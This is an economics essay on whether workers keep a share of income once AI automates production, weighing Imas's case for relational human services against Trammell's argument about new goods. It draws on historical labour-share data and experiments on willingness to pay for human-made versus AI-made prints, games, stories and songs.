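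The outlook changes if most people own some of the machines, or if governments tax the owners and pay the money out. Displaced workers could then buy services even without a job, and the labour share would depend on how much the whole population wants human services. Imas doesn't show that this will happen. He limits his forecast to rich countries, where he thinks rising incomes can fund the transition, and is more worried about poorer countries that make commodities for export. He also told Lichtenberg that "the speed of change really matters", since workers and institutions may be unable to adapt to very fast automation.

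### How many jobs are relational?

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in fields he defines as relational, such as education, care, hospitality and therapy. These already make up roughly a quarter to a third of all US jobs, depending on how one counts them.

But the count shows only where people work, and buyers may want them there for different reasons. Some patients value a nurse's company. They may also need the nurse to lift them out of bed, and would be just as happy with a robot that could do it safely. Hospitals also employ billing clerks, and hotels employ people to wash sheets. Of these kinds of work, only keeping patients company is relational in Imas's sense. The rest is hard to automate or not yet automated, and better machines could do it without disappointing any customer.

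Imas accepts that most of these jobs combine relational work with work that could be automated. He told Lichtenberg that the work of doctors and teachers is half of each. If all 50 million jobs were split this way, their relational work would equal about 25 million jobs, but nobody has measured the real proportion.

He explained to Patel how he would classify a doctor's job. Doctors fill out insurance documents, call pharmaceutical companies and talk to patients. If machines did everything else, a doctor might only deliver the diagnosis and provide support. He would count that work as part of the relational sector if patients would pay more for it than for a service with no human at all.

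Imas expects such work to become the core of the job once machines take over the routine tasks. The number of jobs could still fall. If doctors now spend a third of their day with patients and machines take over the rest, each doctor can see three times as many people. The number of doctors would then fall unless patients wanted three times as much of their time, perhaps through longer or more frequent visits.

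To measure how much people value the human part, Imas proposes a conjoint analysis, which infers what buyers value from their choices between versions of a product. A survey might offer a fully automated medical appointment for $40 and, for $70, an otherwise identical one in which a doctor delivers the diagnosis. If half the respondents chose the doctor, the typical respondent would pay about $30 extra to have a doctor do that task. Repeating the question for other tasks, prices and income groups would show which parts of a job are relational and whether richer people pay more for them.

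Such a survey would be much better than counting jobs by sector, but people may overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. They may also distrust a machine doctor only because they have never used a good one, in which case the extra they would pay for a human one could shrink with experience.

For now, Imas says, "We don't have any data." He says his forecast would be wrong if replacing people in most jobs took away nothing that customers care about. That was the case when engines replaced horses, because passengers only wanted to get somewhere. Patel pointed out, and Imas agreed, that even a perfect survey couldn't yet measure how much demand there will be for machine-made goods that don't exist, such as a drug that keeps making people healthier.

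## Soft drinks, singers and the effect of new kinds of goods

Trammell thinks goods nobody has invented yet are the main reason human services will stay a small part of spending. In the two-good economy, machines only made more of the same good, so people eventually had as much of it as they wanted. Real companies respond to a glut by finding something else to sell. He illustrates this with a soft drink and a singer.

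### Why Coca-Cola Original lost ground

Suppose there were only two soft drinks, Coke and 7Up. If the supply of 7Up kept growing while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, people would tire of 7Up. Its price would eventually fall faster than its quantity rose, and Coke would take a growing share of soft drink spending. In the two-good economy, labour gains for the same reason.

The supply of soda per American has grown many times over in the past century. The Coca-Cola Company has an advantage over workers because it can hold back supply to keep the price up. Workers could do that only if everyone in every industry belonged to one union that set hours to maximise total pay. Yet Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, according to Trammell's Forethought essay.

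Firms supplied the extra soda by bringing out new drinks as well as more 7Up, because nobody could have sold that much 7Up at a profit. They stopped expanding each drink well before buyers had had enough of it. Without the new drinks, the price of Coke could have kept rising, but the reward for inventing an alternative would have risen too. Trammell considers the extreme case, in which a fixed supply of Coke keeps even a small constant share of an endlessly growing economy. One ounce would eventually cost as much as an astronomical quantity of other things. This would mean that nobody, with all those resources, had managed to make a drink that even one person liked better.

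The Coca-Cola Company did much better than its original drink. It had 36.4% of the US soda market in 1984, when it sold Coca-Cola and 16 other brands (Los Angeles Times, *Soft-Drink War Escalates Amid Advertising*). Its share was about 42.3% in 2014 (Fortune, 2015), and its drinks still led in 36 of 41 large US markets in 2025 (Beverage Digest, *Soda Wars*, 2026). The company kept its place partly by selling new drinks, such as Diet Coke, alongside the original. The lesson for workers therefore depends on whether human services are more like a single recipe or a company that can keep adding to its range.

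The comparison has another weakness. Someone who wants a cold, sweet drink can switch from Coke to something else, but someone who wants a person's company won't accept a machine instead. Trammell replies that many products have an identity that rivals can't copy. Champagne has to come from the Champagne region, and only Trappist monks brew Trappist ale. Some people pay extra for these, but other drinks have still gained market share. A new product can draw spending away from an old one without imitating it. This is a good reason to doubt that a unique identity guarantees a large market. But people may want human company much more than they want Champagne, and the drinks examples don't establish how strong that preference is.

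### Singers in medieval Mongolia

Trammell's second example covers a whole economy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 sees that few people sing for a living and that nearly everyone else produces things like horses, cheese and yurts. The economist reasons that Mongolians will get better at producing these things and will eventually have all they want, while a song will take as much of a singer's time as ever. The economist concludes that people will end up spending almost all their money on songs.

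A thousand years later, people still spend close to 100% of their money on other things. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6%. The economist was right that people would tire of horses, but did not foresee goods that no number of horses could replace. Most people would rather have their first car or smartphone than double their number of horses again.

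For almost all of that millennium, however, people had to make the new goods, so workers earned a large share of income even though singers did not. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) uses a model of this kind, in which demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods, to explain why labour has kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation. Trammell agrees that human minds and hands have had a "moat", since nothing else could do what they did. He asks what will happen once the moat is gone and people have only their human identity to sell. We can't tell from the history of Mongolia, because every earlier wave of new goods required workers.

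### How fast do new goods have to arrive?

Trammell adds new goods to his utility function by letting the ceiling on machine output rise:

u(K, L) = N(1 - e^(-K/N)) + (1 - e^-L)

K is machine output per person and L is human labour, as before. N is the most utility people could get from machine-made goods, however many they had, and it rises as new goods appear.

We can think of N as the number of kinds of good. If each kind can provide at most one unit of utility, and people divide K units equally among N kinds, their total utility from machine output is N(1 - e^(-K/N)). The marginal utility of machine output is then e^(-K/N), which depends only on K/N, the number of units of each kind. If output and the number of kinds both grow a thousandfold, the marginal utility of machine output stays the same.

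The table below is calculated from Trammell's function using numbers he didn't supply, so it isn't his forecast. L stays at 1, which keeps spending on labour at 0.37, and spending on machine output is K × e^(-K/N).

| Kinds of machine-made good (N) | Labour share at K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = K | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| N = K^0.9 | 11% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| N = K/ln K | 27% | 27% | 27% |
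| N = √K | 46% | 99% | nearly 100% |

In the first row, new kinds appear as fast as output grows, so people always have one unit of each kind and the labour share is 1/(1 + K). In the last row, when K is 100, people have 10 units of each of 10 kinds, and another unit of any kind is worth almost nothing to them.

The labour share stays constant when N = K/ln K. There are then ln K units of each kind, so the marginal utility of machine output is 1/K and spending on it is always 1. If N grows faster than K/ln K by any constant power of K, the labour share approaches zero, and if it grows more slowly by such a power, the share approaches 100%. To keep the labour share constant, the number of kinds therefore has to grow almost as fast as output. When output rises from 100 to 10,000 units, for example, the number of kinds has to rise about 50-fold.

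However, the dividing line determines only where the labour share ends up. In the second row, the number of kinds rises about eightfold when output rises tenfold. That is slightly too slow to stop labour from eventually getting nearly all income, but labour's share stays below 2% until K reaches about a million billion. People could live through a very long period of high capital income before invention fell far enough behind output to raise labour's share noticeably.

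The dividing line also depends on how quickly people tire of each kind of good. If the utility from x units of one kind is x/(1 + x), which approaches the same ceiling more slowly, the dividing line is √K. With this utility function, the labour share at K = 100 with √K = 10 kinds is 31%, not 99%. Nobody has measured how quickly people tire of goods in general, or how fast N has grown.

### Which inventions count?

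Counting the products on sale would not measure N, because many new products are close substitutes for old ones. A cherry-flavoured cola gives someone with a fridge full of soda little reason to spend more on it, whereas the first car did something that no number of horses could do.

Economists' standard growth models can be badly wrong about new kinds of goods. Many of them explain why larger populations have not brought faster growth by assuming that researchers spread their effort over more and more goods. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that if this explanation were right, then under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the range of goods to what it was in early modern times would be worth as much as a roughly 100-fold rise in consumption, because researchers could concentrate on improving fewer goods. The paper concludes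 that the growing range of goods is probably not the main explanation. Trammell points out that such models usually treat goods as highly substitutable, which makes most new ones a waste of research effort. His own argument depends on the opposite being true of at least some inventions.

When a good becomes more plentiful, its share of spending can rise or fall. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel, but people learned to run cars and jets on it and to make plastics from it, and its share of GDP rose even as production grew a thousandfold. Water takes a smaller share of spending where it is more plentiful, because people have not found enough valuable uses for the extra supply. Trammell expects machines in general to be more like oil, since superintelligent machines would be the most versatile products ever made and could look for new uses themselves. Computer chips may be an early sign of this,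 because better AI models keep adding to what chips can be used for.

That is a reasonable bet for the next few rounds of invention, but a much stronger claim over the very long run. The dividing line in the table requires invention to keep up with production each time output multiplies again. People have kept inventing things they wanted for a thousand years, but that doesn't establish that the supply of such things is unlimited or that buyers will always have room for them. Trammell bases his view partly on the near-infinite range of things that advanced AI could in principle invent, and he accepts that human services could still win.

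### When machines do the inventing

The analysis so far assumes that new goods appear without using any resources. If machines have to invent them, some machines must do research instead of making things for consumers. Trammell therefore lets N depend on the number of machines in research, and argues that the income machine-made goods lose may go to research instead.

His reason is that technology and production are complements. More copies of existing goods can't make up for a lack of new ones, and new designs are useless if nobody makes them. If ideas also get harder to find, so that doubling research less than doubles the range of goods, it is best to put a growing fraction of machines into research. In conventional growth models, technology multiplies the output of people and machines, so more machines can make up for less technology. It is harder to explain with those models why research's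 share of income has risen.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that some machines do research and the rest make consumer goods, and that N is the square root of the number in research. Suppose also that the machines' owners divide them between the two uses to give people the most utility. In either use, each machine earns what one more machine would add.

| Machines per person | Machines doing research | Income from research | Income from machine-made goods | Labour share |
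|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| 100 | 74% | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 94% | 5% | 0.7% |

When new goods needed no research, the same square-root rule gave workers 99% of income at K = 100. All 100 machines made consumer goods, and people had 10 units of every kind. Here only 26 machines make consumer goods, and people have about three units of each kind. An extra machine is still valuable because it can help invent something new. Spending on machine-made goods shrinks as a share of income, as it did in the two-good economy, but the difference goes to research and hardly any of it reaches workers.

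The example assumes that whoever pays for an invention can charge for its full value. In practice, rivals copy inventions and patents expire, so inventors receive only part of the benefit. Owners would then do less research, and the labour share would fall less. The result also depends on machines doing the research without people, as Trammell assumes throughout.

### Preferences against technology in the United States

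*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) is the closest thing to a historical test. It examines why the US labour share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then fell, even though richer households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods.

Hubmer calculated each good's labour share by following payments back through its supply chain, so a car's share includes the pay of steelworkers as well as assembly workers. An earlier draft, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018), covers 362 goods between 1982 and 2007 and links them to the spending of 91,894 households. The labour share of households' purchases was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. If tastes stay the same, economic growth should therefore raise the labour share.

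But equipment was also getting cheaper. Its quality-adjusted price relative to consumer goods fell by about 3.3% a year before 1982 and 6.3% a year afterwards. Labour's share fell most for the goods that relied most on equipment. Hubmer estimates an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.35, high enough for cheaper equipment to lower workers' share of income.

The 2018 draft divides the change in the labour share, in percentage points, as follows.

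| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with cheaper equipment | -3.6 | -8.0 |
| Households get richer and buy more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Households switch to goods that have become cheaper | -0.1 | -1.0 |
| Total change in the model | +0.4 | -5.5 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | -6.8 |

Richer households' tastes cancelled out the effect of cheaper equipment on the labour share for about three decades, until equipment began to improve too fast. If AI makes machine prices fall even faster, those tastes would have to become much stronger to keep the labour share up.

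Imas and Trammell both cite this work. Imas uses it to show that demand can shift towards labour-intensive sectors even while the total labour share falls. Trammell mainly concludes that technology can outweigh the two forces that favour labour, which are cheaper machine goods and higher incomes. He adds that each of Hubmer's 362 goods is a large, changing set of products, in which new and more capital-intensive varieties keep replacing old ones.

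Hubmer's data fit both readings but support the second less directly. He uses a fixed list of goods and doesn't observe new varieties of those goods. A fall in the labour share of cars might mean that carmakers invented a different kind of car or made much the same car with more robots. His results therefore show that technology outweighed tastes, but not that new goods were the reason.

The income effect also doesn't measure demand for human company. The following estimates, from Hubmer's (2023) *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”*, are averages over 1982 to 2012.

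| Sector | Income elasticity | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.97 | 66% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.68 | 71% |
| Education | 1.43 | 79% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.35 | 75% |
| Cars, electronics and similar goods | 1.17 | 66% |
| Housing | 0.46 | 17% |

Arts and entertainment are strong luxuries, as Imas would expect, but they have about the same labour share as cars and electronics. In these figures, a household that buys a new car adds to the demand for labour even if the buyers don't care whether people made it. That part of the income effect disappears once machines can run the whole supply chain.

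Dividing the economy into manufacturing and services hides almost all of the income effect. The two sectors had similar labour shares, so a shift from one to the other did little by itself to raise labour's share of income. The long rise of services is therefore weaker evidence that labour's share will be high in the future. It is also unclear how much of a richer society's spending will go to the owners of buildings and land, because Hubmer finds that housing takes a smaller share of the budget as households get richer, whereas Comin and colleagues estimate that it is a luxury.

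### What happened to the artisans

Imas accepts that machines displaced most traditional craftspeople, but he doesn't think this shows weak demand for human work. Factory-made shirts and chairs met the same needs as handmade ones at a tiny fraction of the cost, and most households chose them because their budgets were tight. Once everyone can easily afford such goods, he expects people to spend more of their money on things they value partly for the person who makes or provides them.

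This argument works only if budgets stop being tight at some point, and Imas doesn't say where that point is. Americans today are far richer than the households that first stopped buying from the local weaver, and clothes and furniture are cheap, yet most people still buy factory-made ones. Trammell made a similar point in his comment on Imas's essay. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods ever since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then. But they spend almost none of their budget on human performers, mostly, he thinks, because there are now so many other things to buy.

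According to Imas, Trammell asks whether the labour share stays high in the very long run, while Imas himself asks which sectors will absorb spending and workers in rich countries as machine-made goods become cheap. Trammell replied that, if so, his own analysis is the relevant one for the future labour share. AI will make existing goods cheaper and people richer, which may both favour human services, but it will also speed up the invention of new goods, which could undo both effects.

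Trammell is right about the labour share, but Trammell's forecast and Imas's can both come true. If displaced workers move into care and teaching, most jobs could be in human services even while those services take a small share of spending. Imas also makes the stronger claim that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, and new goods could make that claim false.

As Imas points out, the comparison with performers is also too narrow to represent human services as a whole. In Hubmer's figures, health care and social assistance made up 17% of American consumer spending on average between 1982 and 2012, hotels and restaurants 6%, education 2.6%, and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1%. A medieval economist who predicted a large market for healers would have been much more accurate than one who predicted a large market for singers. But the 17% also includes spending on drugs,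 buildings and medical knowledge, so it is only a loose upper limit on what people paid for human involvement.

### Can human services multiply too?

Imas told Patel that if machine-made goods grow in variety fast enough and human services do not, the labour share goes to zero. His forecast therefore depends partly on whether people can keep inventing new things to do for each other.

Imas notes that about six in ten people work in jobs that did not exist in 1940, and he expects new occupations such as experience designers, community curators and people who certify where a product came from. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks can reverse the effects of automation on employment and the labour share, but these are tasks in which people have a comparative advantage over machines. If machines can do everything, a new task helps workers in the same way only if buyers want a person to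 do it.

More variety also raises spending on human services less than spending on machine-made goods, because the number of working hours stays the same. To allow for M kinds of human service, we can replace the labour term in Trammell's formula with M(1 - e^(-L/M)). When L = 1, spending on labour is 0.37 with one kind of service and 0.90 with 10 kinds, and it never exceeds 1 however many kinds there are. If machine output is 100 and the number of kinds of machine-made goods grows in step with it, even unlimited variety in human services raises the labour share only from 1% to 2.6%.

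This is because people were never close to having enough human labour. New machine-made goods prevent a glut, but human labour is too scarce for new services to have the same effect. For human services to keep up, an hour of work would have to become more valuable. If new services made each hour 100 times as valuable, workers would receive half of all income in the same example.

Machines might help with that. Trammell mentions that modern sound and video equipment makes concerts more fun, and a teacher with an excellent AI assistant might likewise teach a much better lesson than any teacher can today. But he doubts that this would favour people overall. Once robots can do everything people can, the same equipment should improve a robot's performance at least as much, so the extra value has to come from something only a person can add.

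### Growth statistics when goods are new

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains why GDP may not show which future is arriving. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. A new good can make people better off and still lower this average.

In his example, an economy produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year. Once people spend half their money on quartets, GDP growth falls to 3%, and it approaches 1% as quartets take up nearly all spending. People still have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though people would be consuming the same amount of food in both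 cases.

The slow-growing goods don't have to involve human labour. Copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are now free and effectively unlimited, but growth has not exploded as a result, because readers spend their money on new books, which are scarce while they are new. In Trammell's model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited in this way, but GDP still grows at a constant rate because people have moved on to newer goods by the time each old one becomes free.

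Slow growth in an automated economy could therefore mean that people were spending most of their money on human performers, or on one new machine-made good after another. Workers would receive most of the income in the first case and almost none in the second. To tell the two apart, economists would have to find out who received the money spent on the slow-growing goods.

Expenditure shares are also a poor guide to how much people benefit, as the tap water example showed. If human services held back GDP because they dominated spending, a government could, as Trammell observes, cause explosive growth by banning human labour, but this would make people worse off.

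He gives roughly a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth exceeds 10 times today's rate. The human touch is only one of his six candidates, alongside some aspects of governance and fixed-supply goods such as natural beaches and historical artefacts.

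## Art prints, stories and computer games: do buyers pay more for a human maker?

Models of an automated economy rely on assumptions about how much people value human involvement. Economists have begun to measure this by selling people prints, stories and games, some made by humans and some not. They usually measure willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for a good, and call the answer incentivised when real money is at stake.

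Several of these experiments use the same method to find out what buyers would honestly pay. A buyer names a maximum price, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is below the maximum, the buyer gets the good at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. Because the price is random, naming a low maximum can't make the good cheaper, so buyers do best by naming what it is worth to them.

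### Wanting what others can't have

Imas's case for human-made goods starts with exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, model buyers who enjoy a good more if someone else wants it even more and can't have it. With two people, the good is worth this much to the first:

v₁ + α × (v₂ - v₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are how much each person would enjoy the good for its own sake, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the motive. The second term counts only if v₂ is larger than v₁ and the second person goes without. Suppose Ann values a shirt at $10 for its own sake, Ben values it at $30, and α is 0.5. The shirt is then worth $20 to Ann if Ben can't get one, but only $10 if he can buy one too.

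To test the model, Imas and Madarász offered 118 people from a university pool a T-shirt made for the experiment. They sat in groups of four, six or eight, and each had $15 from an earlier task. Everyone could bid in some sessions, while in others the experimenter rolled a die to exclude one, two or three people. The median bid was $2.50 without exclusion and $5 with it, the doubling Imas mentions in his essay. The paper's introduction gives the increase in willingness to pay as nearly 50%, so the effect is large, but doubling is the higher of the two figures.

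Three further experiments make it less likely that exclusion raises bids simply because people take scarcity as a sign of quality or feel lucky to be able to bid at all. In the first, 274 people competed in auctions for a single shirt. Excluding people at random raised the bids, but excluding those who liked the shirt least had much less effect. The model predicts this, because the winner then has nobody to feel superior to. In the second, 446 people bid online for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. They offered more as the number of others who might miss out grew, but not if they knew that the others wanted the print less than they did. In the last, 100 people bid for the same print, and the median bid was 50% higher when only 60 of them would get the chance to buy.

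These experiments are good evidence that people value exclusivity, but the maker was the same throughout, so they don't test whether people value human labour. Limited-edition trainers from a factory can sell for 800–1,000% more than similar pairs, and the extra money goes mainly to whoever owns the brand or resells the shoes. Exclusivity helps workers only if buyers find human work more exclusive than machine work.

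### One print or 500

Imas tested this in newer research with Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and in how many copies there were. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human work, compared with 21% for AI work. He thinks AI involvement makes an object seem reproducible, however few copies the seller promises to make.

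He described the AI result differently in his June 2026 interview with Patel, saying that the human print lost a lot of value when there were 500 copies, while for the AI print there was "no difference". A gain of 21% would matter to a seller, so the two accounts are consistent only if the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither account includes a sample size or prices in dollars. Both suggest that rarity adds more to the value of human work, but how much more is uncertain.

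The 44% compares a human artist's unique print with a human artist's print that exists in many copies, so it also doesn't measure how much extra buyers pay for a human maker. If human and AI prints sold for $10 each in large editions, the unique versions would sell for $14.40 and $12.10, so the human one would be worth 19% more. Imas told Patel that people valued the unique human print much more than the unique AI print, which suggests that the actual premium was larger than 19%.

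A premium like this may not stop artists from making copies. If being unique adds 44% to a print's price, selling it as an edition lowers the price by about 31%. An artist who could find 500 buyers at the lower price would earn almost 350 times as much from the edition as from a single print. Many artists would therefore choose the edition, and one artist's work could supply hundreds of buyers.

### Games designed by people and by an AI

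In the largest of these tests, 1,025 Americans designed or bought more than 1,600 computer games across three studies (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *Creative destruction*).

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games with an AI coding agent. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent the agent three rounds of instructions, playing the game between rounds. For comparison, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same starting game, and the same coding agent carried them out. The language model couldn't test or improve the game.

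The participants then tried someone else's game and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. On average, they offered $0.37 for games people had designed and $0.47 for games the AI had designed on its own.

Customers also paid less for professionals' games than for the AI's, although the professionals' games got better ratings than the amateurs'. The second study recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and the third had 549 new customers price their games alongside the others. Customers found the AI's games more creative, perhaps partly because the AI wrote down more ideas. Its instructions ran to 235 words per game, compared with 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs. No small group of outstanding human designers beat the AI's best games.

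Customers might still pay extra for a worse game if they knew that a person had designed it, so Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers who had designed each game and didn't tell others. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human ones among customers who weren't told and 6.0 cents more among those who were. The customers who weren't told couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart, and on average put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for AI games and 58.2% for human ones. The informed customers remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so they hadn't overlooked the label. It also made no difference whether the money went to the human designer.

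The experiment makes a strong general preference for human design unlikely, but it could have missed a small premium. Based on the published p-value of 0.79, disclosure could have helped the human games by up to about 7 cents, or roughly a fifth of their price. In the first study alone, the AI's lead was 11.8 cents without disclosure and 7.5 cents with it, though that difference is even more uncertain.

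AI also wrote the code for both kinds of game, so a customer who chose a human-designed game was paying for a few dozen words of human direction. People might care more about a game that someone had spent two years programming by hand. But AI tools are now standard in software, so testing human direction of an AI may be more realistic.

Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that the sums were small, that customers played for only a minute or so, and that they had no prior connection with the designers. The researchers expect the results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books. The studies also favoured human makers in some ways. In the first, the customers were designers themselves, so they knew how much effort a game took and might have sympathised with its maker.

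The designers valued the work for more than the pay. Most said they enjoyed it, and 81% would have paid to put their game on a public website. They offered an average of 36 cents, almost exactly what customers offered to play. So people may keep making games in large numbers even if hardly anyone pays them for it.

### Stories and songs

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a short story about a professor who struggles with the rise of AI, in the style of the author Jason Brown. All 654 readers saw a short biography of Brown and then the same story, but only half were told that ChatGPT had written it. The others were left to assume that Brown had.

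The story broke off halfway. Readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, especially for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they spent about as long reading it and offered about as much work as the other group. Both groups offered to pay about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents.

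Afterwards, 36.6% of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. Among these readers, those who saw the AI label rated the story much lower than those who saw the human label, but offered about as much money.

This is the clearest direct evidence that people's stated preferences differ from what they pay, but it is weaker than it looks. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher typically offered 4.8 cents more. At that rate, the lower ratings for the AI label would reduce payments by only about 1.3 cents, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. Readers were also halfway through the story and probably wanted to know how it ended. Abel and Johnson note that people might be less willing to start a story with an AI label.

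The result was different for music. In a 2024 experiment described in ProMarket, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement varied who had made a song and whether listeners knew. On average, listeners preferred the AI songs, much as customers preferred the AI's games. But when they learned that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it, mainly if they were people who listened to pop. In an earlier experiment with only electronic dance music, disclosure hadn't lowered listeners' ratings.

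This may be because pop fans follow particular singers, while many people use dance music as background. The article doesn't give the amounts, so it is unclear whether disclosure cancelled out the AI songs' advantage or only reduced it. Still, the result shows that a label can affect how much people are willing to pay, even for something as easy to copy as a song.

### Why surveys find a larger premium

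People claim a much stronger preference for human work when they don't have to pay. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. In a crowdfunding experiment, *How to Disclose?* (2026), average willingness to pledge was 4.6 for projects with limited AI involvement and 1.9 for projects with a lot of it.

Ratings show a similar pattern. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the label said AI had made them. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people rated pictures lower even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

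One reason for the gap is that people can express support for writers in a survey without spending any money. Of the readers who told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing, 63.9% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, and they may well have meant it.

Ratings also differ from demand, because a reader can find a thriller inauthentic and still want to know how it ends. The label in Abel and Johnson's study had its largest effects on ratings of qualities such as authenticity and literary merit, which may matter little to someone deciding whether to read on.

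Expectations about quality probably matter too. Backers of a crowdfunding project have to decide before the product exists, so they may take heavy use of AI as a sign that the creator lacks skill. In *How to Disclose?*, more explicit disclosure made people more willing to pledge, largely because it made the creator seem more competent. Someone who only wanted human labour would have no reason to react this way. The game designers also expected AI to do worse than a human at first. Before they saw its work, the amateurs predicted that its game would earn 9 cents less than their own, and the professionals 17 cents less. Once they had read its idea, both groups expected the AI to win. Customers in the game experiment had already played each game when they named a price, so they didn't need the label to judge its quality.

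Finally, surveys often ask people to compare humans with AI directly. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people gave human artists more credit for work done with AI if they had first considered art that AI had made alone. In its summary of the research, Columbia Business School suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by stressing how their work differs from AI's. A shop that sells handmade and machine-made bowls side by side might therefore get a higher premium for the handmade ones than an experiment would find by showing people one item at a time.

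The payments in these experiments were small, and someone spending 50 cents may not consider how the choice affects the future of literature. The payments were also private, and people might pay more for human work if their friends could see it. For cheap entertainment that people buy for themselves, the experiments are better evidence than surveys, but they could underestimate what people would pay for a wedding present or a painting for the living room.

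Buyers who would pay more for human-made art may not be able to recognise it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People tended to believe that their favourite was human-made, even if it wasn't. The respondents who were most negative about AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, and they were more likely than others to think that a person had made it. A taste for human work therefore helps artists only if buyers can check who made it, which is why some markets certify where goods come from.

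### Unique objects, known artists and status

The difference between surveys and payments doesn't explain everything, because the payment experiments also disagree with each other.

| What people could buy | Number of copies | Effect of knowing the maker on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Art print (Imas and Mandel) | One | Much higher for human work |
| Pop song (Friedrichsen and colleagues) | Easy to copy | Lower for AI work |
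| A minute of a computer game (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Easy to copy | None detected |
| The end of a short story (Abel and Johnson) | Easy to copy | None detected |

Uniqueness explains three of the four rows. Someone who buys the only copy of a print owns something nobody else can have, while spending a minute on a game doesn't stop others from playing it. This also fits the finding that the human-made print lost value when there were 500 copies. The song is the exception, since one person's listening doesn't stop anyone else from hearing it.

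The fact that the artist was known could explain the result for the song. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes discovering the band Geese. He loved their album, then read everything he could find about them, and the songs came to mean more to him. He argues that people who buy art enter a relationship with the artist. The game designers were anonymous, so nobody could have had such a relationship with them.

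Abel and Johnson's readers had a named author with an impressive biography, but this made no difference to what they paid. However, a paragraph about a stranger is a poor substitute for years of following a writer, so the study is only weak evidence against Imas's explanation. Imas's own example is also ambiguous, because he loved the album before he knew anything about the band, and reading about musicians costs little or nothing. A listener could be strongly attached to human artists without spending much more on them.

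*Generative AI and Artists* (2024) finds that people prefer AI images made with an artist's name in the prompt, and will pay more for products that carry those images. Part of a known artist's appeal is therefore a style that a machine can imitate without new work from the artist.

Status is a third possibility. Visitors can see a print on the wall, and its owner knows that other people don't have it. Nobody else sees a minute of play in an online experiment. However, Imas and Madarász found that people paid for exclusivity even when they were anonymous, so the motive doesn't seem to need an audience. It does depend on other people wanting the same thing, and hardly anyone wants a stranger's one-minute game.

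The existing experiments can't separate these explanations, because prints and games differ in all three respects at once. A better test would sell the same image both as a single print and as an unlimited download, and let some buyers get to know the artist first. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a design that removes at least one complication. They select human and AI images that people can't tell apart, so style doesn't reveal the maker, and auction them for real money. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an extension to a broader online sample and to mugs with poems on them. Bidders in some groups learn whether a person or an AI made the picture or poem.

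For now, uniqueness and a known artist seem more plausible reasons for buyers to pay more than a general preference for human work. That would be bad news for most creative workers, who make copyable things for people who have never heard of them. Imas's own historical example supports this. When photography arrived, painters turned to new styles and painting flourished, but many portrait painters lost their livelihoods because their customers had mainly wanted a likeness, and a photograph was cheaper.

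### From a premium on one item to total spending

Suppose someone who wants one print for the hallway values an AI print at $10 and a human-made one at $12. If the AI print sells for $8, the buyer will pay up to $10 for the human-made print. If the price of the AI print drops to 10 cents, the buyer will pay at most $2.10 for the human-made one, because buying the AI print would leave them $9.90 better off. The buyer still values the human-made print $2 more, but the most the artist can charge has fallen by almost 80%.

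The most a buyer will pay for the human version is generally the price of the machine version plus the premium. So a premium of 20% or even 44% gives human makers little protection once machine-made versions are nearly free. For the games, even the informed customers preferred the AI's designs, so a human designer would have had to charge about 6 cents less than the price of the AI's design to attract the average customer.

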